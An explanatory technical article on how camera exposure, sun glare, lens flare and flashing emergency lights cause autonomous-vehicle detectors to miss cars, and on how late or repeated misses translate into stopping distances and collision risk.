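Changing the camera's exposure gives a fairer comparison of bright and dark than altering the finished picture. For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) took 37,558 photographs of household objects such as cups and laptops in a blacked-out room. They lit each scene at two levels, roughly equivalent to an overcast day and twilight, and used all combinations of shutter time, aperture and sensor sensitivity. Overall, the 16 detectors they tested did worse on overexposed photographs than on underexposed ones. Missed objects were the largest part of the error score, and they increased quickly as photographs became more overexposed or more underexposed.

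With image classifiers, the order was reversed and underexposure did more harm, so which of the two is worse can depend on the task even when the photographs are the same. The overexposed photographs also included much larger departures from the best exposure, because photographs were nearly black at a thirty-second of it but nearly white only at 256 times it. The objects stood still, so long exposures caused no motion blur.

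Kotseruba and Tsotsos showed 43 people some of the photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked what was in them or how many objects there were. Accuracy fell to chance on the darkest photographs but stayed high on the overexposed ones, where people did better than nearly all of the AI models that answered the same questions. A car that a network struggles to find in an overexposed picture may therefore be obvious to a driver.

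The two researchers suggest that the training data are partly to blame. In popular datasets, 50% to 80% of the photographs with recorded camera settings were taken in automatic mode, so most are probably well exposed.

Liu and colleagues compared exposures for cars, and their results point the other way. They trained a detector on images from each camera setting and measured the distance at which AP fell to 0.5:

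| Light reaching the sensor | 12 ms | 0.12 ms | 0.012 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lux (bright sunlight) | 125 m | 140 m | 100 m |
| 10 lux (dark late afternoon) | 130 m | 35 m or less | 35 m or less |

In bright sunlight, an exposure a hundred times longer than the best of the three tested reduced the distance by 15 m, and one a hundred times shorter reduced it by 40 m. In the dark scenes, exposures that were too short reduced it by at least 95 m. Underexposure therefore reduced the distance more than overexposure did. However, the true optimum may lie between the tested times, so the two exposures in sunlight may not be equally far from it.

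The detectors in this experiment were trained on badly exposed images, while those in *SNAP* were trained mostly on ordinary photographs, which could explain part of the disagreement. A detector can learn what cars look like in a pale image, but training cannot recover a signal lost in noise. When Liu and colleagues used the best exposure for each light level, darkness itself shortened the detection range by only about 10 m. However, their darkest scenes were late afternoons, not nights, and the experiment did not examine motion blur.

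### When the camera measures the wrong part of the scene

A vehicle's camera sets its exposure automatically by metering, which means measuring the light in all or part of the image. It has to adjust the exposure to the scene because a single exposure covers a limited dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest light the sensor can record at once. The sensor that Liu and colleagues simulated has a range of 55 decibels, or about 560 to 1. Their scenes had ranges between 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, so a single exposure could not capture the full range of some scenes.

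If the camera meters the whole image, a bright sky can shorten the exposure and leave cars in the shade dark and noisy. Liu and colleagues therefore metered a central region covering about 1% of the image. On average, this worked as well as combining three exposures, but it failed in a scene with a white car in the centre and a red car on the right, in the shadow of a building. The shiny white car reflected so much light that the camera set a short exposure, which left the shaded area noisy, and the detector missed the red car.

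The researchers then simulated the same scene with exposure bracketing. The camera takes three pictures in quick succession, with exposures of 12, 0.12 and 0.012 milliseconds. For each pixel, the software keeps the highest value that has not clipped and corrects it for the exposure time. The white car's highlights come from a short exposure and the shadow from a long one. The detector found the red car in the combined picture.

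Cases like this were too rare in the simulation to lower the average score. Their cause is also easy to misread. The red car is in a dark part of a bright scene, so someone sorting misses by the brightness of the whole picture might count this one as evidence that bright scenes cause misses.

### Sun, headlights and lens flare

When a strong light shines into a lens, some of it scatters between the glass surfaces and lands elsewhere on the sensor. This flare appears as streaks, coloured spots or a pale veil, and can hide a car that would otherwise be well exposed. Flare adds light to some parts of the picture and not others, unlike multiplying every pixel by the same factor.

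Ceccarelli and Secci drew flare onto KITTI images. Average precision fell from 87% to 60% for FastBox and from 89% to 57% for SqueezeDet+. The two detectors that used paired cameras lost at most 13 points. The researchers suggest that the unaffected second camera helped and that the flare often covered only a small part of the image.

They did not test flare in their driving simulation, because it would have had to change with the sun's position and the vehicle's movement. They tested 17 other camera failures, with 150 drives for each, and ran another 150 drives with clean images. The network driving the vehicle had only four collisions with clean images. The most harmful failures were a completely black image, strong blur, strong noise, condensation and a broken lens. Moderate brightening was not among them, but it is a far milder change than blackness, so these results do not show whether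 bright or dark images are worse. Even with black images, some drives on straight roads succeeded, because the vehicle kept driving ahead and nothing was in the way. With the less severe failures, most collisions happened in turns, and the network usually still avoided a vehicle directly in front.

Tests of car detection with a real low sun in the picture appear to be rare. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that the sun's height strongly affected several networks in a driving simulator, but it tested them on stop signs. In its most severe case, the sun was directly ahead of the vehicle, set to 10 degrees below the horizon, and the sign carried markings designed to deceive the networks. Glare, dusk and the markings all contributed to that failure, so it is a poor guide to how sunlight affects car detection. Official investigators have examined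 crashes in glare, but a crash record alone rarely shows what the detector registered.

### Flashing emergency lights

The most detailed recent measurements of how strong lights affect car detection concern emergency vehicles. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested whether these vehicles' flashing lights could disturb a detector, after a series of crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance switched on hit parked emergency vehicles. They fitted a white Honda Civic with red and blue lights and filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second. They then ran four general-purpose detectors on the film: YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

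While the lights were off, the confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. When they were on, the scores of YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN repeatedly dropped below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Footage from the cameras of six other driver-assistance products and a phone gave similar results.

To check that the flashing was responsible, the researchers compared its rhythm with that of the detection scores. A light sensor measured about 1.3 flashes per second for one set of lights, and the scores of all four detectors rose and fell at the same rate. At that rate, the score recovers within a second, so the detector usually detects the car again, but the losses recur for as long as the lights flash.

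How often the detector misses the car depends on the lights and the confidence threshold. With a set of blue lights, Faster R-CNN still scored the car at 0.9 or higher in about 90% of frames. With red and blue lights, the score was below 0.4 in about 20% of frames. Colour probably doesn't explain the difference, since scores fluctuated about equally with blue, yellow and red lights in a separate test.

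Darkness made the effect much stronger. Feldman and colleagues filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from 5 m away, ten times between daylight and darkness, with the lights on and off. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in full daylight and 0.59 in the dark, which would still count as a detection at a threshold of 0.5. With the lights off, scores stayed high at every light level, even when the light meter read 0 lux. For a car this close, the detectors' scores fell substantially only when a strong light was combined with darkness.

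Longer camera exposures made the scores fluctuate more, while higher sensor sensitivity made them fluctuate less. Both changes normally brighten a picture, so clipping alone can't explain their opposite effects. The phone used for this test may have changed another setting in response.

Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to Faster R-CNN, but none compensated for these brief losses of detection. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, and the four detectors they tested had been trained on COCO's everyday photographs rather than on road images. The experiments therefore show a plausible contribution to the crashes but do not establish what caused them.

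### Are distant cars more vulnerable?

Poor light probably makes distant cars harder to detect than nearby ones. If the sky behind a nearby car clips, the outline of the roof disappears from the image, but the detector can still use the windows, lamps, wheels and the dark shadow underneath. A car 100 m away may be little more than an outline, so losing part of it leaves the detector with little else to use.

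Noise also affects small objects more, because a network has fewer pixels over which to average it out. Averaging over n pixels reduces random noise by a factor of √n. In a KITTI image, a number plate covers about 36 pixels at 30 m and 4 pixels at 100 m. If each pixel varies by 10%, the plate's average brightness varies by about 1.7% at 30 m and 5% at 100 m. The whole rear of the car covers 140 pixels at 100 m, so its average brightness varies by less than 1%. In the dark, a distant car may therefore remain visible as a blob when the details that identify it as a car are lost in the noise.

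The experiment by Liu and colleagues varied both light and distance, and the figures in the table above fit this expectation. In the dark scenes, a poor exposure reduced the distance at which AP fell to 0.5 from about 130 m to 35 m or less. This is a large loss of range, but it doesn't prove that AP fell more for distant cars than for near ones, because an equal loss at every distance could produce the same figures. For example, if AP fell in a straight line from 0.9 at 10 m to 0.5 at 130 m, a poor exposure that lowered it by 0.32 at every distance would bring it down to 0.5 at about 35 m. Comparing the loss in AP at each distance would show whether distant cars were affected more.

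The long-range results also make detection look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers counted only cars that appeared large enough for a person to recognise in the exposure tests. This removed 24% of the cars, mainly distant ones and those largely hidden by other objects.

Feldman and colleagues filmed the Ford Fiesta from 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 m. With the flashing lights on, Faster R-CNN's average score was highest at 10 m. Closer up, the lights overexposed much of the image. Farther away, the flare hid the car, which filled only 0.9% of the frame at 30 m. These results come from one car, one phone and distances of no more than 30 m, but they show that a strong light can be a problem at close range too.

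### What helps

**Recording a wider range of light.** High-dynamic-range cameras record bright and dark areas in one image, often by combining several exposures. This prevents misses like that of the red car in the shade, but objects can move between exposures. Contreras and colleagues assume three exposures of 33 milliseconds each, for a total of 136 milliseconds including detection with the largest version of YOLOv10. A car crossing at 15 m/s would move 1 m between the start of the first exposure and the start of the third. The three exposures in the simulation by Liu and colleagues take only about 12 milliseconds in total, so the delay depends heavily on the exposure times.

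Contreras and colleagues propose a sensor that needs only one exposure, because each pixel restarts from zero when it reaches its maximum. If the pixels restart at 256, the car and sky from the clipping example, with values of 270 and 330, become 14 and 74, which preserves the difference of 60 levels between them. Such a sensor can also create false edges, because neighbouring values of 250 and 260 become 250 and 4. Software removes these by assuming that neighbouring pixels never differ by more than half the range. For images brightened by a factor of 4, the method raised the F1 score of the largest YOLOv10 version from 27.1 to 48.1, compared with 62.3 for unclipped images, but the sensor existed only in simulation. *Autoregressive High-Order Finite Difference Modulo Imaging* (2025) also reports better detection on KITTI with simulated sensors of this kind.

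**Choosing a better exposure.** Cameras usually adjust exposure to produce a well-exposed picture, but the detector can still miss cars in one. Comparing exposure methods on the road is difficult because a vehicle can't drive through the same moment twice. Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field*, instead record each scene at several exposures and compute what the camera would have recorded at any other exposure. The computed images differ from real ones by less than 1.8%. Similar recordings of traffic would let researchers choose exposures by the number of cars detected.

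Software can correct the brightness of a badly exposed picture, but it has to estimate any lost detail. *Unsupervised Exposure Correction* (2025), which used photographs taken at between a quarter and eight times the normal exposure, found that adjusting brightness did not make up for lost texture. Another option is to give the detector the sensor's raw values, before processing can clip them. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, detectors trained on raw and on processed images did equally well in daylight. Raw images may be more useful in scenes with extreme contrast, but they can't recover detail where the light exceeded the sensor's limit.

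A lens hood blocks stray light from outside the camera's view, but not light from a sun or headlight within the picture. Cleaning removes condensation and ice, both of which severely affected all six detectors in Ceccarelli and Secci's tests. Most of the dirt and scratches they tested had little effect, but they added these to ordinary images, without a strong light shining through the dirt or scratches. Feldman and colleagues list fine scratches among the causes of flare.

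**Handling flashing lights.** Feldman and colleagues found that existing programs for removing flare were too slow for driving and barely improved detection. Their system runs the original detector on the original image and a second, specially trained detector on a copy with the flare removed. On films of real emergency vehicles, it raised the average confidence for cars by 0.20 and the lowest confidence by 0.33 with two of the detectors they tested. Running two detectors could add false alarms.

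A vehicle could instead detect the flashing lights themselves. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) describes a system that detected active blue lights on a moving emergency vehicle in more than 91% of frames by day and 99% by night. It works best in the dark, when the lights disturb a car detector most. In daytime tests with a stationary emergency vehicle, detection was nearly perfect up to 20 to 30 m, with an average error in direction of less than 2 degrees, or about 1 m sideways at 30 m. Beyond that distance, the system still detected the lights in some frames, which may be enough for a warning but leaves the vehicle's position uncertain.

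## Why can a car that is detected only when closer still be dangerous?

A vehicle keeps moving while its computer processes an image and its brakes take effect, so the detector has to find a stopped car early enough for the vehicle to stop. At 110 km/h on a dry road, the vehicle travels about 82 m during this delay and the braking that follows. If the detector misses the car at 82 m and finds it only at 40 m, the vehicle hits it at almost 90 km/h. The KITTI score would not count the miss at 82 m, because it leaves out cars that appear so small in the image.

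### The distance needed to stop

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at speed v, and t seconds pass between the first detection and the start of braking. During this delay, the vehicle covers v × t. It then brakes with a constant deceleration a. Braking takes v / a seconds at an average speed of v / 2, so the vehicle covers another v² / (2a). The detector must therefore find the car at a distance of at least

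required distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s) covers 15.3 m during a 0.5-second delay and another 66.7 m while braking at 7 m/s², so it needs 82 m to stop.

If the detector first finds the car at a shorter distance d, only d − v × t remains for braking. Every metre of braking lowers the square of the speed by 2a, so

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − v × t))

If the vehicle detects the car at 60 m, it has 44.7 m left for braking and hits the car at about 63 km/h. If it detects the car at 40 m, it has 24.7 m left and hits it at about 87 km/h. If it detects the car at less than 15.3 m, it hits the car before it starts braking.

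A braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last part of its braking distance. Halfway through that distance, it still has 71% of its initial speed. Detecting a car even slightly too late is therefore dangerous. If the vehicle needs 82 m to stop but the detector finds the car at 80 m, the vehicle hits it at 19 km/h.

### Wet roads and moving cars

A vehicle's maximum deceleration is roughly the road's friction coefficient times 9.81 m/s². *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. Braking at 7 m/s² requires a coefficient of about 0.71, and a vehicle travelling at 110 km/h then needs 82 m to stop. With a coefficient of about 0.41, it can brake at only 4 m/s² and needs 132 m. With 0.25, the value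 the NIST researchers use for a wet road, it needs about 206 m.

The table gives the impact speed at 110 km/h with a delay of 0.5 seconds:

| First detection at | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | stops in time | 58 km/h |
| 80 m | 19 km/h | 73 km/h |
| 60 m | 63 km/h | 86 km/h |
| 40 m | 87 km/h | 98 km/h |
| 20 m | 106 km/h | 108 km/h |

A moving lead car leaves more room to brake. If it drives at a steady speed, the closing speed replaces v in both formulas. A vehicle doing 110 km/h behind a car doing 70 km/h closes at 40 km/h and needs only 14 m on a dry road to slow down in time.

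If the lead car brakes to a halt, the vehicle behind needs more room than that, but less than for a stationary car, because the lead car covers some distance while it brakes. With u for the lead car's speed and b for its deceleration,

required gap = v × t + v² / (2a) − u² / (2b)

A lead car that brakes from 70 km/h at 7 m/s² travels another 27 m, so a vehicle following at 110 km/h needs a gap of 55 m when the braking starts. If both vehicles are doing 110 km/h and brake equally hard, the gap only has to cover the 15 m that the following vehicle travels before it starts to brake. The end of a stationary queue on a motorway requires a much longer gap, because the queue doesn't move forward while the approaching vehicle brakes.

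The first formula also gives the highest safe speed for a known detection distance. A detector that reliably finds stopped cars from 60 m allows about 92 km/h on the dry road and 72 km/h on the wet one. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), a paper on automated landing, describes the same constraint and defines the detection distance as the greatest distance at which the system always detects an obstacle. The vehicle has to assume that there could be an obstacle just beyond that distance. An average detection distance is not enough, because the detector finds many cars only when they are closer than the average.

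### What happens between detection and braking

Half a second is a fairly optimistic delay, since the NIST researchers cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles from Google and Mercedes-Benz. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, the required distance at 110 km/h on a dry road rises from 82 m to 94 m.

A vehicle that hasn't detected an obstacle may also speed up. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) accounts for this in a test where a robot vehicle approaches a stationary object at 50 km/h. With a one-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the simple formula gives a stopping distance of 33 m. The test uses a stricter safety model, RSS, which assumes that the vehicle accelerates during the delay. At the test's acceleration limit of 2 m/s², the required distance rises to about 40 m.

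Waiting five more frames to confirm that a detection is not a false alarm takes a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second. A vehicle moving at 110 km/h travels about 5 m in that time. If the detector first found the car at exactly 82 m, this delay alone would make the vehicle hit it at 30 km/h. At 10 frames per second, the vehicle travels 15 m during the five frames and hits the car at 53 km/h.

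A system can detect an object sooner by combining evidence across frames. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) tested such a method on KITTI and measured delay as the number of frames between an object's first appearance and its first detection. At any given rate of false alarms, the method had a shorter average delay than detectors that process each frame separately.

The planner also needs to know whether the car ahead is stationary. A camera system can work this out from how fast the car grows in the image, but distant cars grow slowly. In a KITTI image, a stationary car 80 m ahead is 13.5 pixels high. If the autonomous vehicle is approaching at 110 km/h, the car is 14.1 pixels high a tenth of a second later, and normal errors in the bounding box can easily hide this change. After half a second, the car is 16.7 pixels high, which is a much clearer sign, but the autonomous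 vehicle has travelled 15 m by then.

If the tracker loses the car and then treats it as a new object, the speed estimate has to start again. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) includes a simulated test of this problem, in which the vehicle detects the obstacle in every frame but sometimes loses track of it. Losing track can disrupt the speed estimate and lead to unsafe driving, even when no detections are missed.

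Brakes take time to reach full force. If the force rises steadily over 0.4 seconds, the effect is about the same as an extra delay of 0.2 seconds, or 6 m at 110 km/h. Together with five frames of confirmation at 30 frames per second, this adds 11 m to the required distance. If the original half second includes neither delay, a vehicle that detects the car at 82 m hits it at about 45 km/h.

Average precision barely reflects delays in detection. Suppose a car is in view for 100 frames and the detector misses it in 10 of them. Recall is 90% whether the misses are scattered or all come at the beginning, but at 10 frames per second, missing the first 10 frames delays the first detection by one second. *CaTDet* (2018) also measures the average delay, because the first detection determines when the vehicle can respond. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) compared a wide range of detectors in *A Delay Metric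 for Video Object Detection* and found that most methods designed for video greatly increased the delay while their average precision hardly changed.

### Why misses come in runs

A detector may find a car in one frame, lose it in the next and find it again soon after. Ramanagopal and colleagues note that this flicker often happens even when little in the scene has moved. Misses are more dangerous when they continue for longer than the tracker can compensate for, or when they come before the car is first detected.

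The number of misses a vehicle can afford depends on its spare distance. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) calculates how many times the perception system can measure the distance to an obstacle before the vehicle has to brake:

number of chances = spare distance × frames per second / speed, rounded down

If a detector can find cars from 100 m and the vehicle needs 82 m to stop, the spare distance is 18 m. At 110 km/h and 10 frames per second, the detector has five chances to detect a car while the vehicle can still stop in time.

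Suppose a detector misses the car in 30% of frames. If the frames were independent, it would miss the car in five successive frames with a probability of 0.3⁵, or on about one approach in 400. But successive frames show the same car at nearly the same distance, in the same light and against much the same background, so whatever caused the first miss is probably still there a tenth of a second later.

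A simple model of this effect makes the chance of a miss depend on the previous frame. Suppose the detector still misses 30% of frames overall, but a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time. The probability of five misses in a row is then

0.3 × 0.9⁴ = 0.20

or one approach in five. The average run of misses lasts 10 frames, compared with 1.4 if the frames were independent.

Simulations of perception errors use models of this kind. *Modeling Perception Errors* separately varies the share of time in which the vehicle misses an obstacle and the average length of each gap in detection, which can be up to 10 seconds. *PEM* (2023) gives each set of external conditions its own probabilities of switching between "detected" and "missed".

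A tracker that treats misses as independent can drop a real car too soon. In *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a case from KITTI in which a lidar detector missed a distant lead car for three frames and then detected it again. The distance and black surfaces, which absorb laser light, probably contributed to the misses.

In one calculation, a tracker starts with a 99.9% probability that a car is there, and the detector then fails to find it in three frames in a row. If a visible car has a 5% chance of being missed in each frame, independently of the others, three misses are so unlikely that the probability falls to 11%. If misses tend to persist, it falls only to 87.5%. In tests on 10 KITTI scenes, allowing for persistent misses improved the tracking score only slightly, from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simple lidar detector and from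 86.4 to 86.6 with a stronger one. The score covers false alarms and mix-ups between vehicles as well as misses.

### How many misses lead to a crash?

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many missed detections it takes for a vehicle travelling at a city speed of 40 km/h to hit a stopped car. Their detector uses lidar, but the calculation works the same way for a camera. The vehicle normally brakes gently, at 2.01 m/s², to stop 4 m behind the car, so it starts braking about 35 m away. Its emergency braking is also fairly weak, at 2.86 m/s².

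An interruption in detection is most dangerous when the vehicle is 19.65 m from the car and has slowed to about 29 km/h. If the vehicle stops detecting the car there, it may accelerate at up to 3.02 m/s². At that rate, it is back at about 34 km/h after 0.48 seconds and has travelled another 4 m. Even emergency braking then needs almost all of the remaining 15.5 m, so a longer interruption leads to a crash.

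At 10 frames per second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. These are in addition to the nine misses the tracker tolerates, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames.

Salay and colleagues then estimated the probability of at least 14 misses in an approach of 55 frames. In 1,479 uncrowded KITTI frames with a car ahead, the detector missed it 5.2% of the time. They raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error and assumed that the frames were independent. The resulting probability was about 1 in 87,000. For crowded scenes, they had only 67 frames and so allowed for a larger error, and the probability was about 1 in 500.

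Both estimates depend heavily on the assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame. A miss rate of 5.2% could mean that the detector misses each car in about one frame out of 20, or that it misses about one car out of 20 in every frame and always detects the others. The first case is nearly harmless with this tracker, while the second leads to a crash at about one stopped car in 20. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a reasonable assumption only for typical cars, and that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector kept missing one stopped car in 1,000, the probability of a crash in uncrowded scenes would be nearly 90 times their estimate.

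Misses can also depend on location. Ramanagopal and colleagues mapped the errors their system found along a route in Oxford, and several intersections had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. Their system finds misses by looking for inconsistent detections, so it can't find a car that the detector never picks up. The longest runs of misses are therefore the hardest to count without labelled data.

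### The NIST stop-sign study

The NIST researchers used the stopping distance as a test of perception. In their study, published in January 2026, a simulated vehicle approaches a stop sign at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h). Five detectors process its camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. The researchers count any score below 0.20 as zero, then average the five scores.

Their formula for the stopping distance, with the speed s in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction coefficient f, is

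stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

With a reaction time of one second and a coefficient of 0.75, the calculated stopping distance is 25.84 m, although the experiments use 25.55 m. The mean score has to reach 0.75 before the vehicle comes within this distance. It also has to stay there as the vehicle gets closer, because a vehicle that loses the sign again might stop braking.

The first round had 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4), which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Some copies of the paper print the number as "9726" because the mark for footnote 6 has run into it. A second round added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction, including trees, graffiti and altered signs.

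Many scenarios met the criterion. In clear weather with no obstruction, the mean score passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance and kept rising. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather settings. Thicker fog lowered YOLOv8's scores at every degree of obstruction, and the model's results were least consistent when the fog was dense and the sun was below the horizon.

The researchers describe eight failures in detail. In four of them, a parked ambulance partly hides the sign:

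| Conditions | Mean score at 25.55 m | Reaches 0.75 at about |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | near 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rainy night | near 0 | 12.5 m |
| Rainy day | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Night with rain and fog | near 0 | 11 to 12 m |

The ambulance evidently caused most of the delay, since the detectors were already far too late on a clear day and bad weather shortened the detection distance by only another metre or two. A vehicle that detects the sign at 13.5 m and takes one second to react has almost no distance left for braking. It would pass the sign at nearly 48 km/h, or hit a stopped car in the same place at that speed.

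On the rainy night, the mean score also dropped from 0.68 to 0.55 as the vehicle approached, then recovered. The swings were larger with an altered sign in clear daylight, where the mean score started at about 0.65, fell to 0.15 at 31.55 m and rose to 0.40 at the stopping distance. With the sun low and directly ahead, it was also about 0.40 at the stopping distance, so glare made little difference there. In dense fog, it was only 0.02.

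The researchers also drove a real vehicle towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person, with a human driver in control in both trials. At 25 mph (40 km/h), the mean score stayed close to zero from 39 m to the stopping distance of about 19 m, and the detectors consistently missed the sign. The score reached 0.75 only at about 13 m. With a reaction time of one second, an automated vehicle would still have been travelling at about 36 km/h when it reached the sign.

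At 10 mph (16 km/h), the mean score passed 0.75 at about 28 m, but it fell from 0.85 to 0.15 when the vehicle was about 10 m away and recovered at about 7 m. The stopping distance at this speed is about 6 m, so the vehicle could still have stopped in time, although the drop violated the criterion. There was only one trial at each speed, so the difference between the two results can't be attributed to speed.

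These results do not carry over directly to missed cars. A stop sign is about 75 cm wide, less than half the width of a car, so it appears much smaller at the same distance. The detectors were trained on COCO's everyday photographs rather than on road scenes. The simulator's weather is simplified, and its images have no motion blur.

The threshold of 0.75 is also an assumption the researchers made for this scenario. If four detectors score the sign at 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the mean is 0.72 and the scenario fails, although a vehicle using any one of those four would probably brake.

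The criterion is lenient in other respects. It uses the dry-road distance of 25.55 m even in heavy rain, although the researchers' own formula gives 50.72 m for a wet road. It also implies hard braking, at about 7.2 m/s². At the gentle 2.01 m/s² in the example by Salay and colleagues, the vehicle would need about 58 m.

### When late detection is harmless

At low speed, a vehicle needs so little distance to stop that the detector usually has plenty of time. At 30 km/h on a dry road, it needs 9 m, and a car at that distance is about 120 pixels high in a KITTI image. Missing the same car at 60 m does no harm if the detector finds it before it is 9 m away.

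A car that is moving away needs no reaction either. If the lead car is doing 120 km/h and the ego vehicle 110 km/h, the gap grows whether or not the detector finds the car. The gap can shrink if the lead car brakes, so the detector still has to find it eventually.

Where there is room, a vehicle can also steer around the obstacle. Suppose it has to move 2 m sideways with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², first towards the free lane and then back to straighten out. This takes

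2 × √(2 / 4) = 1.4 seconds

at any speed. The table compares the required distances, including a delay of 0.5 seconds:

| Speed | Braking, dry road | Braking, wet road | Steering, dry road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 13 m | 16 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 31 m | 27 m |
| 80 km/h | 46 m | 73 m | 43 m |
| 110 km/h | 82 m | 132 m | 59 m |
| 130 km/h | 111 m | 181 m | 69 m |

The distance needed to steer around a car grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of speed. Above about 70 km/h on a dry road, steering therefore takes less distance than braking. At 110 km/h, a vehicle that detects a car 60 m ahead cannot stop in time but has just enough room to swerve.

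*Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022) reports a similar advantage for driverless race cars. In simulations, the distance needed for a reliable swerve levelled off at about 100 m at speeds above 200 km/h. The team nevertheless aimed to detect objects at 130 to 150 m, partly because a car at 300 km/h travels 17 m during a processing delay of 0.2 seconds. The simulations gave the planner the exact positions of all objects. On a public road, the vehicle also has to check that the next lane is free, and if it misses a car there, the swerve can cause a collision.

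## Which missed detections lead to a collision?

A missed detection leads to a collision if the vehicle hits a car it would have avoided had the detector found it. Finding such misses requires a closed-loop test, in which the detector's output controls the brakes. Dreossi and colleagues ran one with the braking system that had prompted their maps of missed cars. Their method first narrows the search to the speeds and distances at which a miss can affect whether the vehicle collides, so they had to test only a few images in the full simulation.

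### A perfect camera and a useless one

The simulated vehicle has a camera and a radar that measures the distance to obstacles within 30 m. Beyond that range, the braking system relies on an image classifier to detect whether the camera image contains a car. If the classifier detects one, the system goes into a warning mode, in which the driver should brake. If the driver doesn't react, the system brakes automatically. Once it calculates that a crash is unavoidable, it brakes fully to limit the damage.

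Each run starts at a speed between 0 and 40 mph (64 km/h), with a stationary car up to 60 m ahead. The run counts as a crash if the distance to the car ever falls to zero.

The researchers simulated this whole range twice without using a real network. In the first simulation, an imaginary classifier was always right, and in the second it was always wrong. Comparing the two shows where a miss could matter:

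| Always right | Always wrong | Effect of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | None, because the vehicle stops anyway |
| Crash | Crash | None, because the vehicle crashes anyway |
| Safe | Crash | Possible crash, so the pictures need testing |

They call the starting conditions in the last row the "region of uncertainty", and they used the maps of missed cars only for those conditions. In one of them, the vehicle starts at 25 mph (40 km/h) with the car 40 m away. AlexNet's map for dark pictures showed misses in the middle of the road at that distance, so the researchers ran the full simulation with a dark picture of a car there, and the vehicle hit the car.

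### Eight runs

The simulation continues after an impact. Its result is the smallest distance reached, which is negative if the vehicle has driven through the car's position.

| Start | Car in the picture | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | Middle of the road | −24.6 m |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Middle of the road | −23.9 m |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Right-hand edge | 9.1 m |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Middle of the road | −24.4 m |
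| 31 mph, 56 m | Left-hand edge | 12.4 m |
| 24 mph, 35 m | Not stated | 7.4 m |
| 25 mph, 45 m | Not stated | 7.7 m |
| 28 mph, 50 m | Not stated | 9.9 m |

The two starts that appear twice are the most informative because speed, distance and brightness were the same each time. The braking model uses only speed and distance along the road, so the difference between a crash and a stop 9 or 12 m short of the car must come from AlexNet's output. On a real road, a car at the edge might not be in the vehicle's path.

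Dreossi and colleagues mark the last three runs as "benign" misclassifications, meaning that AlexNet missed the car and no crash followed. A run that starts in the region of uncertainty always ends in a crash if the classifier is wrong throughout, so either AlexNet recognised the car at some point in these three runs, or they started outside the region.

Inception-v3's isolated miss, a car 4.9 m away, did not affect whether the vehicle crashed, because the system doesn't use the camera at that distance. The simulated vehicle hits a stationary car 4.9 m ahead at any speed from 4 to 40 mph, whether or not the classifier detects it.

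The paper pairs each run with a single picture. At 25 mph, the vehicle takes 0.9 seconds to get from 40 m to the edge of the radar's range, and a camera recording 10 frames per second would take about nine more pictures in that time. AlexNet might have recognised the car in one of them.

The group tested a second simulator in which the camera was the only sensor, although the obstacle was a cow. Their network classified 95% of its validation pictures correctly. When they fed the misclassified pictures into the simulation, most led to a collision.

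### Would a real car have crashed?

A missed detection by the camera probably wouldn't lead to a collision, at least at 25 mph on a dry road. With the half-second delay and the braking of 7 m/s² assumed earlier, a car needs about 15 m to stop from that speed, half the radar's 30 m range. On the wet road, at 4 m/s², it needs about 21 m. Even braking at 2.6 m/s² would stop the car within 30 m.

The simulated system must therefore have braked more gently than that, or started later. Its crash at 4 mph is further evidence of this, since a real car needs little more than 1 m to stop from walking pace. The study shows that a missed detection can cause a crash in one particular system, but the speeds and distances it lists as dangerous don't apply to other systems.

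Under the same assumptions, a range of 30 m is enough to stop from speeds up to about 62 km/h on the dry road and 49 km/h on the wet one. The simulated speeds go up to 64 km/h, so a system that braked this well would have almost no region of uncertainty on a dry road.

The region would be large on a motorway. If the camera of a vehicle travelling at 110 km/h misses a stopped car and the radar finds the car at 30 m, the vehicle hits it at 97 km/h. A longer-range radar would shrink the region, provided it detects the car.

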